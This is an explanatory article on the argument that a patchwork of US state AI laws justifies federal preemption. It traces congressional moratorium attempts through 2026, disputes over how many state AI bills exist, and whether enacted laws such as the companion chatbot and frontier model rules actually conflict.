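# The "Patchwork of State AI Laws" Argument for Federal Preemption and Its Critics

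## The patchwork argument and the attempts to act on it

The patchwork argument is a case for national control of artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States. Its advocates say the states are writing so many different AI rules that any company operating nationally will have to do separate work to comply with each set. They want Congress to override those rules before the burden slows American AI development. Since the spring of 2025, advocates have usually cited a count of more than 1,000 AI bills in one year. Critics reply that the count is inflated, that few of the bills become law, and that fewer still place duties on AI companies. Congress has considered several proposals based on the argument but, as of December 2026, has enacted none.

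### Bills, preemption and moratoria

The number of bills that state legislators file can be far larger than the number of rules that companies face, because a bill binds no one until it becomes law. Committees can let it die, the chambers of the legislature (two in every state but Nebraska) have to agree on one text, and the governor can sign or veto it.

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when the two conflict or when Congress intends to regulate a whole field alone. A statute can also name the kinds of state law it displaces, which is called express preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025) note in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that courts may presume Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, and so read an unclear preemption clause narrowly.

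In this debate, a moratorium is a federal ban on states passing or enforcing AI-specific laws for a fixed number of years. It is a kind of express preemption, but Congress can impose one without writing any AI rules of its own.

### The argument, premise by premise

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, gave the argument its best-known form on the legal-analysis site Lawfare in May 2025. The article, Frazier and Thierer (2025), *1,000 AI Bills*, breaks down into four premises and a conclusion:

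1. States are filing AI bills in unprecedented numbers.
2. The laws that result will differ from state to state.
3. Complying with differing laws is costly, above all for small firms.
4. That cost weakens the United States in its competition with China.

Conclusion: Congress should override the states.

Frazier and Thierer reported 1,000 AI bills in just over four months of 2025, or almost eight a day. They acknowledged that not all would pass and that some were federal. Thierer separately warned of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. In October 2025, the startup advocacy group Engine was still using "over 1000 bills" in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*. There is disagreement about what the figure counts.

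The Lawfare article calls some of the bills wise, a concession that those who later use the article tend to drop. It praises bills that would study how government bodies use AI, bills that promote its use inside government, and "Right to Compute" bills in Montana and New Hampshire that protect public access to computing. It also praises a Utah programme in which companies work out safeguards with the state in return for lighter regulation. The 1,000 therefore includes bills that the two most prominent advocates of preemption, who wrote the article, would be glad to see pass. The article says that "most" of the other state activity is an attempt to regulate AI in advance of any harm, but it gives no count.

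Frazier and Thierer object mainly to two kinds of bill. The first places safety duties on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Frazier and Thierer argue that it would in effect have set rules for the whole country, because so many leading developers work in California. The second kind tries to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by software that helps decide matters such as hiring or lending. Colorado enacted such a law in May 2024. Frazier and Thierer object that these laws treat new products as guilty until proven innocent. They grant, however, that AI has amplified some harms that existing law already covers, and that public worry about deepfakes and children's safety has a basis.

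The article argues that the laws will diverge because of how they are drafted. Bills define "artificial intelligence" differently and draw different lines between developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them in business. They also use open-ended terms such as "reasonable care", which each state's courts would have to interpret. New York's RAISE Act, then a pending bill on frontier models, would have required a yearly inspection by an outside party. If several states passed similar laws, developers could need different auditors applying different measures in each state.

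That is plausible, but in May 2025 it was still a forecast. A working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states had coordinated the leading discrimination bills with the aim of producing a uniform law. Frazier and Thierer cite the group as evidence of how far the movement had spread, but it is at least as good evidence that states can reduce the differences between their laws without Congress.

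Advocates rely on testimony to argue that a patchwork is costly. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, how a patchwork of burdensome state rules would affect American competitiveness. Altman replied that it "would be quite bad", said it was hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with fifty different sets of rules, and asked for "One federal framework that is light-touch". A year earlier, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had expressed misgivings when he signed his state's discrimination law. He wrote that a patchwork of state laws would "tamper innovation and deter competition" and that Congress should supply "a needed cohesive federal approach".

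Polis's statement is stronger evidence than Altman's, since a governor has little reason to criticize a law he is signing. Altman was describing fifty regimes that did not exist, and OpenAI is not a small firm. Both men wanted a federal framework, which a moratorium alone would not provide.

The case for small firms comes mostly from their investors and trade groups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, calls them "Little Tech". Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, said in an interview in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that the country could not have a national strategy alongside "a state-by-state patchwork where companies have to comply with different laws". The reasoning is that reading fifty statutes and hiring lawyers costs about the same for a firm of ten people as for one of ten thousand, so it takes a larger share of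 the small firm's money. The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, went further, saying state rules were already "a complete barrier to entry for startups". The passage, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, names no state law or startup.

The argument about small firms also applies more to discrimination laws than to rules on frontier models. Discrimination laws can apply to any company that builds or uses a hiring tool, while frontier model rules apply first to the few developers able to train those models.

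Frazier and Thierer quote Representative Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as saying that America must not "regulate like Europe or California regulates" if it is to beat China. Perault called the release of a strong model by the Chinese company DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment". Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has most consistently linked competition with China to the patchwork argument. In a September 2025 opening statement, which the committee published as *Sen. Cruz*, he described an AI race with China and presented a legislative framework with five aims, one of which was to prevent a patchwork of "often-conflicting state AI regulations".

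Cruz named no two state laws that conflict, in the sense that a company could not obey both. A company can obey two different disclosure rules by doing more paperwork. The least supported step in the argument is the link between compliance work and the standing of American AI against China's, because the Lawfare article does not estimate how much of that work it would take to change that standing.

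The constitutional part of the case for preemption is stronger, because the Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states and AI products routinely cross state lines. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for a16z, proposed that Congress govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Few people deny that Congress may preempt state AI laws. The dispute is over whether it should and what should replace them.

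Frazier and Thierer proposed two options to Congress. They preferred a uniform national standard that would expressly displace state rules, with few exceptions beyond matters such as local policing and schools. If that proved too hard, Congress could pass a "learning period moratorium", a pause on new AI rules while policymakers study which problems deserve attention. They traced this idea to an R Street report of May 2024. Laws of general application, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would stay in force throughout.

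They cite two precedents, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. The tax law is the closer match because, by their own description, the spaceflight moratorium held back federal regulations. The spaceflight law shows that Congress is willing to delay rules for a young industry, but not that it has done so by blocking state laws.

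### From the budget bill to the FRONTIER Act

Five days after the Lawfare article appeared, a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium as part of that year's Republican budget bill, and the full House passed the bill on May 22, 2025. As Frazier and Thierer describe the text, it barred states and cities from enforcing laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include software that scores job applicants. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

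The choice of a budget bill was tactical, because under the reconciliation procedure such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule excludes provisions that have no budgetary effect or only an incidental one. That caused trouble for Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate. His first version applied nationwide whether or not a state took federal money, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, and he tied it more closely to broadband funding after the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the revised version let states draw on a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Texas itself stood to lose access to that money because its Republican governor had just signed a broad AI law.

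The parliamentarian cleared the revised text, and its backers had cut the pause from ten years to five by the time of the vote, as the employment law firm Fisher Phillips recounts in *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. The Senate still removed the pause by 99 votes to 1.

In November 2025 President Trump revived the effort, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and not "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). *Another preemption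 defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, blamed both defeats on Scalise and Cruz asking Congress to remove state rules without offering a meaningful federal standard.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Such an order does not itself preempt state law, and Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), immediately objected that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows the dispute through the year. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on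 a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency lacked that power too. By then Colorado had replaced its 2024 law with a milder one, before any court ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Elsewhere the order did little to discourage legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

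The White House returned to Congress in March 2026 with a legislative framework that was narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The framework would have kept states from regulating AI development, which it described as "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI. It would have left general child-protection laws in place, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

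The first preemption draft with a Democratic co-author came in June. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to back preemption before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to the legal research institute LawAI. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and left laws on the use of AI in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the laws it would have preempted, including a California law on disclosing training data, part of another California law on watermarking, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The largest developers would instead have faced federal duties, including audits twice a year, with penalties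 of up to $1 million a day.

The draft answered the complaint that preemption meant no rules at all, but it did not satisfy the critics. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". A ceiling bars states from demanding more than federal law does, which a floor allows.

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) still lists preventing "a patchwork of state regulations" as a purpose. The bill would bar new state obligations on AI developers only for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state rules for deployers and users. The leading House bill now applies mainly to rules on frontier models,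 one of the two kinds of law that Frazier and Thierer set out to stop in 2025.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

Neither chamber has voted on it. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to the headline of Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a separate bill. It would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Those talks had stalled by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz thought any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the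 November elections and January.

Democrats won those elections and will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that the result "won't end America's AI patchwork", though it could bring a federal standard. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 Trahan published a summary of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones.

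A federal floor would meet Carson's objection. It would help a company that wants one rulebook much less, because the strictest state laws would remain in force and could still differ from one another.

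## What the bill counts include

At least three organisations counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, so the figure that Frazier and Thierer made famous is a real count. Others counted 385, 210 and 56 over roughly the same period. The totals differ mainly because the organisations define "AI bill" differently. About 70% of the bills on one of the longest lists would place no duty on industry.

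### The broad counts

MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* is a public tracker from a firm that follows state bills for hundreds of clients. The firm pooled those clients' varied interests into one list, which includes bills on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), study committees, "right to compute" bills, budget items for AI investment or education, self-driving cars and facial recognition. A bill that pays for AI classes counts the same as a bill that requires safety audits. MultiState warns readers about this, treats the rising total as a sign of lawmakers' interest, and notes that less than 15% of state bills become law on average.

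MultiState counted fewer than 200 bills in 2023 and about 635 in 2024, of which 99 became law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reports 1,136 bills introduced and 136 enacted in 2025 through November 21. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives full-year figures of 1,208 introduced and 144 enacted, or about 12% enacted. By March 2026, MultiState's tracker already listed 1,561 bills in 45 states, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

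The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers, keeps the other widely quoted list. It had 1,033 bills for 2025. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*, which draws on an NCSL official, says that 38 states adopted about 100 measures that year. The two lists diverge for 2026. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that NCSL had just over 800 bills in March. That was about half of MultiState's total for the same month. Part of the gap may come from the 23 states that let unfinished 2025 bills carry over into 2026, since a tracker can count those bills again or leave them out.

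A third broad database comes from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab. Winters and Weiland (2025) used it to argue the critics' case in *Debunking The Deregulators*, a paper for the Consumer Federation of America. On August 11, 2025, the database held 1,065 bills, of which 219 had become law. Other counts of enacted laws are much lower. MultiState had 136 three months later, and New York University counted 159 for all of 2025, according to Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. The Vanderbilt count is probably higher because the database, as Winters and Weiland remark, "includes everything". It was an odd choice for them, since almost any other source would have better supported their point that few AI bills become law.

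### The narrow counts

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, published in October 2025, counted 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect companies that build or use AI. The Forum, a non-profit that studies data and privacy law, left out bills that mention AI only in passing, updates to criminal statutes, and bills in areas such as elections, housing and public education. It counted 20 bills as "enrolled or enacted", including nine that had passed both chambers but still awaited a governor's signature at publication. Its "enacted" total therefore uses a looser definition than MultiState's, although it covers a much narrower set of bills.

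The exclusions can leave out laws that bind private companies. New York enacted a law in 2025 against software that helps landlords coordinate rents. MultiState lists it among the laws that bind private companies, but it is a housing measure, and the Forum's 20 do not include it.

The tracker kept by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is stricter still, covering only bills that apply to private organisations across many industries. Winters and Weiland found 56 such bills in its July 2025 update, six of which had passed. Their description of these as the bills that opponents of regulation fear is too favourable to their own side, because the tracker omits bills on a single sector or use, including AI in hiring, which also worry the startup lobby. The tracker can also make a bill look more burdensome than it is, because it records voluntary measures, such as a risk assessment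 that earns a company legal protection, in the same way as mandatory ones.

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, tried to capture every AI-related bill and counted 385, about a third of MultiState's number. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) gives the period as January 2023 to October 2025 in one place and as the 2025 session in another. If the longer period is right, the gap is wider, because MultiState counted nearly 2,000 bills over those years.

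| Tracker | Period | Bills it includes | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Full year 2025 | Anything related to AI, including studies, budgets and self-driving cars | 1,208 | 144 |
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | To August 11, 2025 | "Everything" on AI | 1,065 | 219 |
| NCSL | 2025 | AI bills of all kinds, including government use, schools and crime | 1,033 | About 100 |
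| Brookings, in Denford and colleagues | To October 2025 | All AI-related bills the researchers identified | 385 | 44 on governance, plus others |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025, as of October | Bills that could affect private developers and deployers | 210 | 20, including 9 awaiting signature |
| IAPP | To July 2025 | Private-sector bills that apply across industries | 56 | 6 |

### Adler's recount

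Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, did the best-known recount in 2025. Adler reviewed the bills behind the 1,000 figure, along with other people's analyses of them, and estimated that about 40% did not seem to be about AI. About 90% of the rest placed no specific requirement on AI developers, and some of those helped the industry. Adler also estimated that about 80% of state bills never become law.

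Applied to 1,000 bills, the first two percentages leave 600 that concern AI and 60 that would impose specific requirements on developers. If those 60 passed at the average rate, about 12 would become law that year. Adler said it would be surprising if more than about 40 of the bills proposed in a year mattered for frontier AI development, and expected the vast majority of those to fail. Adler also asked critics of state regulation to point to actual contradictions between the laws instead of implying them by citing a large number of bills.

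These are one reader's estimates, but there is support for each. Keyword searches can put irrelevant bills on a list. The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, checked its search terms against about 650 bills that people had classified by hand. It then dropped 36 patterns, including "data", "bias", "token" and "temperature", that kept turning up in legislation on other subjects. The tracker now separates bills mainly about AI from bills in which AI is a tool in another field, such as medical diagnosis.

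The Future of Privacy Forum published a better test of Adler's second percentage in a supplement to its report. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted the NCSL's bills by whether they would oblige industry to do anything, and found that 295 would and 685 would not, a split of roughly 30 to 70. These figures leave out 53 of the 1,033 bills. Health accounted for 13.3% of the NCSL list, government use for 12.5%, education for 10.6% and crime for 8.8%. Only 10.5% carried the label "private sector use", though bills under other labels can also bind companies.

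Adler was right that most of the thousand bills do not regulate business. But the count of 295 is about five times the 60 that Adler's percentages imply, most likely because Adler counted duties on developers while Gluck and colleagues counted duties on industry as a whole. Their count would include duties on companies that do not develop AI, such as an insurer that may not let software reject a claim on its own or a clinic that must tell patients when it uses AI.

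Adler's 40 is therefore good evidence against the claim that a thousand bills threaten the development of frontier models, but it does not address the complaint of venture capitalists and startup groups, which is about companies that build ordinary products with AI or use it in their business. For them the relevant number of proposals in 2025 was probably between the Forum's 210 and the 295 in the NCSL data. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that the NCSL tracked 589 "private sector" AI bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. That is twice what Gluck and colleagues found, although a bill can concern the private sector without requiring anything of it.

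In a fact check that Poynter (2025) published in June, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, PolitiFact used NCSL data to look at the laws that had passed. At that point, legislators had filed more than 1,000 bills, and 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 measures. Most of the enacted laws dealt with health, government use, crime, employment, elections and the courts. Many of the pending bills would have made it a crime to produce child sexual abuse material with AI.

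### Errors in both directions

Paired bills inflate the introduced count. In New York and several other states, legislators often file the same text in both chambers to produce one law. MultiState merges the New York pairs in its list of enacted laws but counts them separately in its list of introductions. Suppose legislators file 100 such pairs and enact 20 of them. The tracker would show 20 laws from 200 bills, a success rate of 10%, when 20% of the proposals became law. This helps both advocates of preemption, who get a larger headline number, and critics, who often cite the low success rate.

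Copying between states has a similar effect. A Massachusetts bill on frontier models reproduces the text California adopted, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. A tracker counts it as one more AI bill, yet a developer that already complied with California's law would have little new to do. Identical bills raise the count while making the laws more uniform, although people usually take a high count as a sign that the laws differ.

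The share of bills that pass is also a poor guide to burden, because some kinds of bill pass much more easily than others. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), Denford and colleagues found that 38.6% of bills on "responsible governance" had passed (44 of 114), compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust. Bills to protect individuals had the lowest passage rate. The researchers suspect that the governance bills are mostly routine institution-building that few people oppose. If so, the average rate overstates the chances of the bills that companies worry about. In MultiState's breakdown, only 28 of the 144 laws from 2025 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers.

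The number of bills can rise while the number of new laws falls. By March 2026, MultiState had counted more AI bills than in all of 2025. But Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states that had enacted any fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states. Ten of the states without a new law, including California, were still in session, so the year-end figures could look different.

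Winters and Weiland's last argument is weaker. They point out that state legislators introduce nearly 250,000 bills a year on all subjects, of which 1,000 is 0.4%. That is true, but a company that sells hiring software is not affected by the number of bills on unrelated subjects such as fishing licences.

In other ways, the bill counts understate regulation, because they omit city laws and the binding rules that agencies write without a new bill. In 2025 California's privacy agency was completing regulations that require notices, risk assessments and a right to opt out when companies use automated systems for significant decisions, and New Jersey was also drafting rules. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to audit the algorithms they use in hiring. Frazier and Thierer raised the problem of city rules in their original article, and the critics do not address it in their recounts.

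Annual counts also leave out laws from earlier years, which companies still have to obey. MultiState's totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to 243. Its wider tally of "major actions" on AI over several years, which includes regulations and executive orders, stood at 271 at the end of 2025. California had the most, with 38, followed by Texas with 16. Unlike a count of introduced bills, this tally measures what is in force. But many of these actions bind only governments or people who misuse AI, so 271 is no better than 1,000 as a measure of burden.

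### How advocates of preemption have responded

Frazier and Thierer wrote their original article before Adler's recount. They claimed in it that most state AI bills were attempts to regulate, which is hard to reconcile with the NCSL data, in which 70% of the bills imposed no obligation on industry.

Frazier and Thierer made a better argument in their June 2025 guide to the moratorium. They asked readers to imagine that only New York and Illinois passed their pending bills on frontier models. Developers would then face two sets of reporting requirements and regular outside audits, and the costs would "quickly add up", especially for smaller labs. By this argument, two states are enough to create a patchwork, whether the total number of bills is 1,000 or 40.

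Other advocates have also shifted their emphasis from the number of bills to their content. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, dismissed most of the 2025 bills as harmless but saw "numerous substantive" ones in 2026. Engine, a startup group, counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, but wrote that the volume "matters less than the requirements and prohibitions" in them. In December 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, announced its yearly survey of state AI bills without giving a total. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, bases the case on "varying definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards".

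In a March 2026 podcast episode, DC EKG's *State AI Laws, Preemption and Health Innovation with Adam Thierer* (2026), Thierer again spoke of more than a thousand state bills. He also argued that some states were trying to set national standards from Albany or Sacramento. This is a different complaint, because if California's rules become the national standard in practice, companies have one demanding rulebook to follow, and the number of bills in the other 49 states hardly matters.

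## What the enacted laws require and whether they conflict

Frazier and Thierer argued in 2025 that two states are enough to create a patchwork. If they are right, a short list of laws does not rule one out. A company needs to know which laws apply to it and whether it can follow all of them with one product. Most of the AI laws that states enacted through 2025 place no duty on private companies. Companies can comply with most of the rest at the same time, although the separate work required for chatbots grew in 2026.

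### Whom the laws bind

MultiState sorted the 136 AI laws it had found by November 2025 into four groups. The largest, with 65 laws, restricts making or sharing deepfakes. Another 19 laws apply only to government bodies, such as a California law that makes police disclose when they used AI to write a report. A further 26 create no duties and instead do things like set up study groups. The remaining 26, or 19%, are private-sector mandates. The total number of laws that bind companies is slightly higher, because a few of the deepfake laws also apply to websites. In Texas, for example, AI apps and sites that host sexual deepfakes must remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

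Only five of the 26 mandates are broad, and three of those are from California. SB 53 covers frontier models. A second California law stops companies from arguing in court that their AI caused a harm autonomously, and a third will bar platforms from knowingly offering generative AI systems that leave out required hidden labels. Texas's HB 149 bans certain uses, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating on purpose. Utah's law only extends an older law on telling customers when they are dealing with AI.

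The other 21 laws each deal with a particular trade or product, so most of them don't apply to most companies. For example, Nevada utilities may not let AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency, and food delivery apps in California must let customers reach a person.

The results are similar over a longer period. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, from 12 states, set rules for developers or deployers. Hayden was responding to David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had described fifty states "going in fifty different directions".

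The figure of 33 is probably too low. MultiState's 26 mandates from 2025 alone come from 13 states, one more state than Hayden found over three years. Hayden must have used a narrower test or missed some laws. Even if the figure were much higher, most of the 276 would still impose no duties on companies.

Hayden also argues that the laws express a consensus among Americans that lawmakers should study AI, people should keep control of important decisions, and companies should be open about their systems and answer for the harm they cause. This is a consensus about aims, and two states that agree a chatbot should not pass for a person can still require companies to build different notices and show them at different times. Hayden accepts that the laws differ in definitions and wording, and that a narrow form of federal preemption could be useful.

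### When two laws differ

If two states' laws on the same subject match, a company can comply with both by doing the same work. If one is stricter, complying with it also satisfies the other. If they contradict each other, a company can't obey one without breaking the other.

Nebraska and Texas both limit the use of AI in health insurance, but Texas's law is stricter. Nebraska does not let AI be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary. Texas forbids claims reviewers from letting an automated system make an adverse decision. An insurer that has clinicians make every such decision in both states complies with both laws.

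Often two state laws are each stricter on a different point, and a company subject to both has to meet the stricter requirement on each. Sometimes the stricter law is a ban. Illinois does not allow AI to provide therapy, while Utah allows mental health chatbots that disclose they are not human and follow rules on advertising and data. These laws do not contradict each other, because a company can sell its chatbot in Utah and stay out of Illinois. But it cannot follow the Illinois rule everywhere without giving up the product. Laws that differ this much are a patchwork even if they do not contradict each other, so Adler demanded too much in asking critics of state regulation to point to contradictions.

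Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation describes three possible outcomes of state lawmaking in general. States may converge on nearly identical laws. They may settle on a handful of frameworks, of which the strictest usually becomes the national standard, as Ball thinks has happened with data privacy. Or they may produce a true patchwork of laws too varied to group neatly. The laws in Ball's patchwork need not contradict each other, but they must vary enough that no single state's law can serve as the rulebook for the rest.

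Copying between states should make their laws more alike, but there is little good evidence on how much copying happens. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a 2025 study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues searched 1,804 state and federal bills for text from three model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. One came from a civil rights group, one reportedly from the software company Workday, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council. The researchers called a bill highly similar to a template if it closely matched at least ten of the template's sentences. They found about 12 bills highly similar to the civil rights template, nine to Workday's and four to the council's.

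Few legislators borrowed heavily from these templates. But the study did not compare every bill with every other, so it does not show that legislators rarely borrow from each other. A bill that reproduced California's SB 53 would not have counted as a copy. The data stop in April 2025, before states passed most of the chatbot laws.

Companies are another source of shared text. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to write chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. Laws drafted by the same company would be more uniform, but they might not protect people as well.

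### Companion chatbots in four states

Companion chatbots, which hold continuing, human-like conversations with users, are a good test of whether state laws conflict because so many states have legislated on them. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws enacted by September 2026. The table shows the main duties at that date in California, New York, Washington and Republican-led Georgia. The California and New York laws were already in force, and the Washington and Georgia laws take effect in 2027.

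| Duty | California | New York | Washington | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always to known minors | To all users | To all users, and the chatbot may not claim to be human | To all users |
| Respond to signs of self-harm | Refer users to crisis services, publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report yearly | Detect signs and refer users to crisis services | Detect signs and refer users to crisis services | The same, with extra steps for repeated or severe cases |
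| Check users' ages | No duty | No duty | No duty | Make a reasonable estimate, in proportion to the risk of sexual content |

California and New York both require chatbot reminders every three hours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) covers users of all ages and also requires a notice at the start of a conversation, at most once a day, but does not mention breaks.

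Neither rule is stricter in every respect, but an operator can comply with both by telling every user at the start that the chatbot is not human, then repeating this every three hours with a suggestion to take a break. A shorter interval in another state would not create a conflict. A Florida bill that Ball criticized would have required a reminder every 60 minutes, and an operator that used that interval everywhere would also have met the three-hour rules.

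The states' self-harm rules are also similar. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as published by Public.Law, forbids companies to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. California also forbids operating one without a protocol. Companies there must publish the protocol and report on it, which adds paperwork for one state but need not change the product. Georgia requires further steps for repeated or severe cases, which take extra design work, but a company could do that work once and use it everywhere.

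Enforcement is harder to standardize. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, California lets injured users sue, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. A California user who wins can recover at least $1,000 per violation. The same mistake can therefore cost a company very different amounts in the two states.

A company also has to work out where its product counts as a companion chatbot. Most of the twelve laws cover only systems that act like people and sustain a relationship, but five, in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, use broader language about simulating human conversation. Every one of these states except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes, so a retailer with a customer service bot may need legal advice only for Hawaii.

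Connecticut's law is the hardest to meet with a single nationwide product design. Other states mostly require reasonable measures to prevent harmful conversations with minors, but Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Safeguards that comply with Washington State's law might not be enough in Connecticut, and a cautious company might exclude minors there.

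### The RAISE Act moves closer to SB 53

Rules for frontier models have become more alike since Frazier and Thierer warned about them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they apply recognised standards to their most capable models. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models.

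New York enacted its RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) summarises its main duties as a safety framework and incident reporting within 72 hours. Legislators then passed an amendment to bring the law closer to California's, and Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the amendment as enacted.

The yearly outside inspection that Frazier and Thierer objected to appears to have been dropped, because Brennen treats the California and New York laws as a single model and describes yearly third-party audits as an Illinois addition to it. A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm also seems to have been dropped. Hayden still attributed it to the RAISE Act in April 2026, but Brennen's July summary of the California and New York laws mentions only safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports.

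New York's 72-hour reporting deadline remains stricter than that of SB 53, which as enacted gave developers 15 days to report most incidents. A developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It still has to check whether the two states define an incident the same way, but that is a small task for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

New York and Illinois, the two states in Frazier and Thierer's example, both had frontier AI laws by August 2026, but only Illinois's appears to require audits. If more states add audits and each sets its own standard, developers could still face the duplication that Frazier and Thierer feared. So far, the states have mostly built on California's law. Connecticut adopted only one provision of the California and New York model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

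### Colorado replaces its discrimination law

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the other law that advocates of preemption cited most. It gave developers and deployers a duty of care to reduce the risk of algorithmic discrimination and required deployers to assess the impact of AI systems used in important decisions. Legislators delayed the law until June 2026 and replaced it that May, so those duties never took effect.

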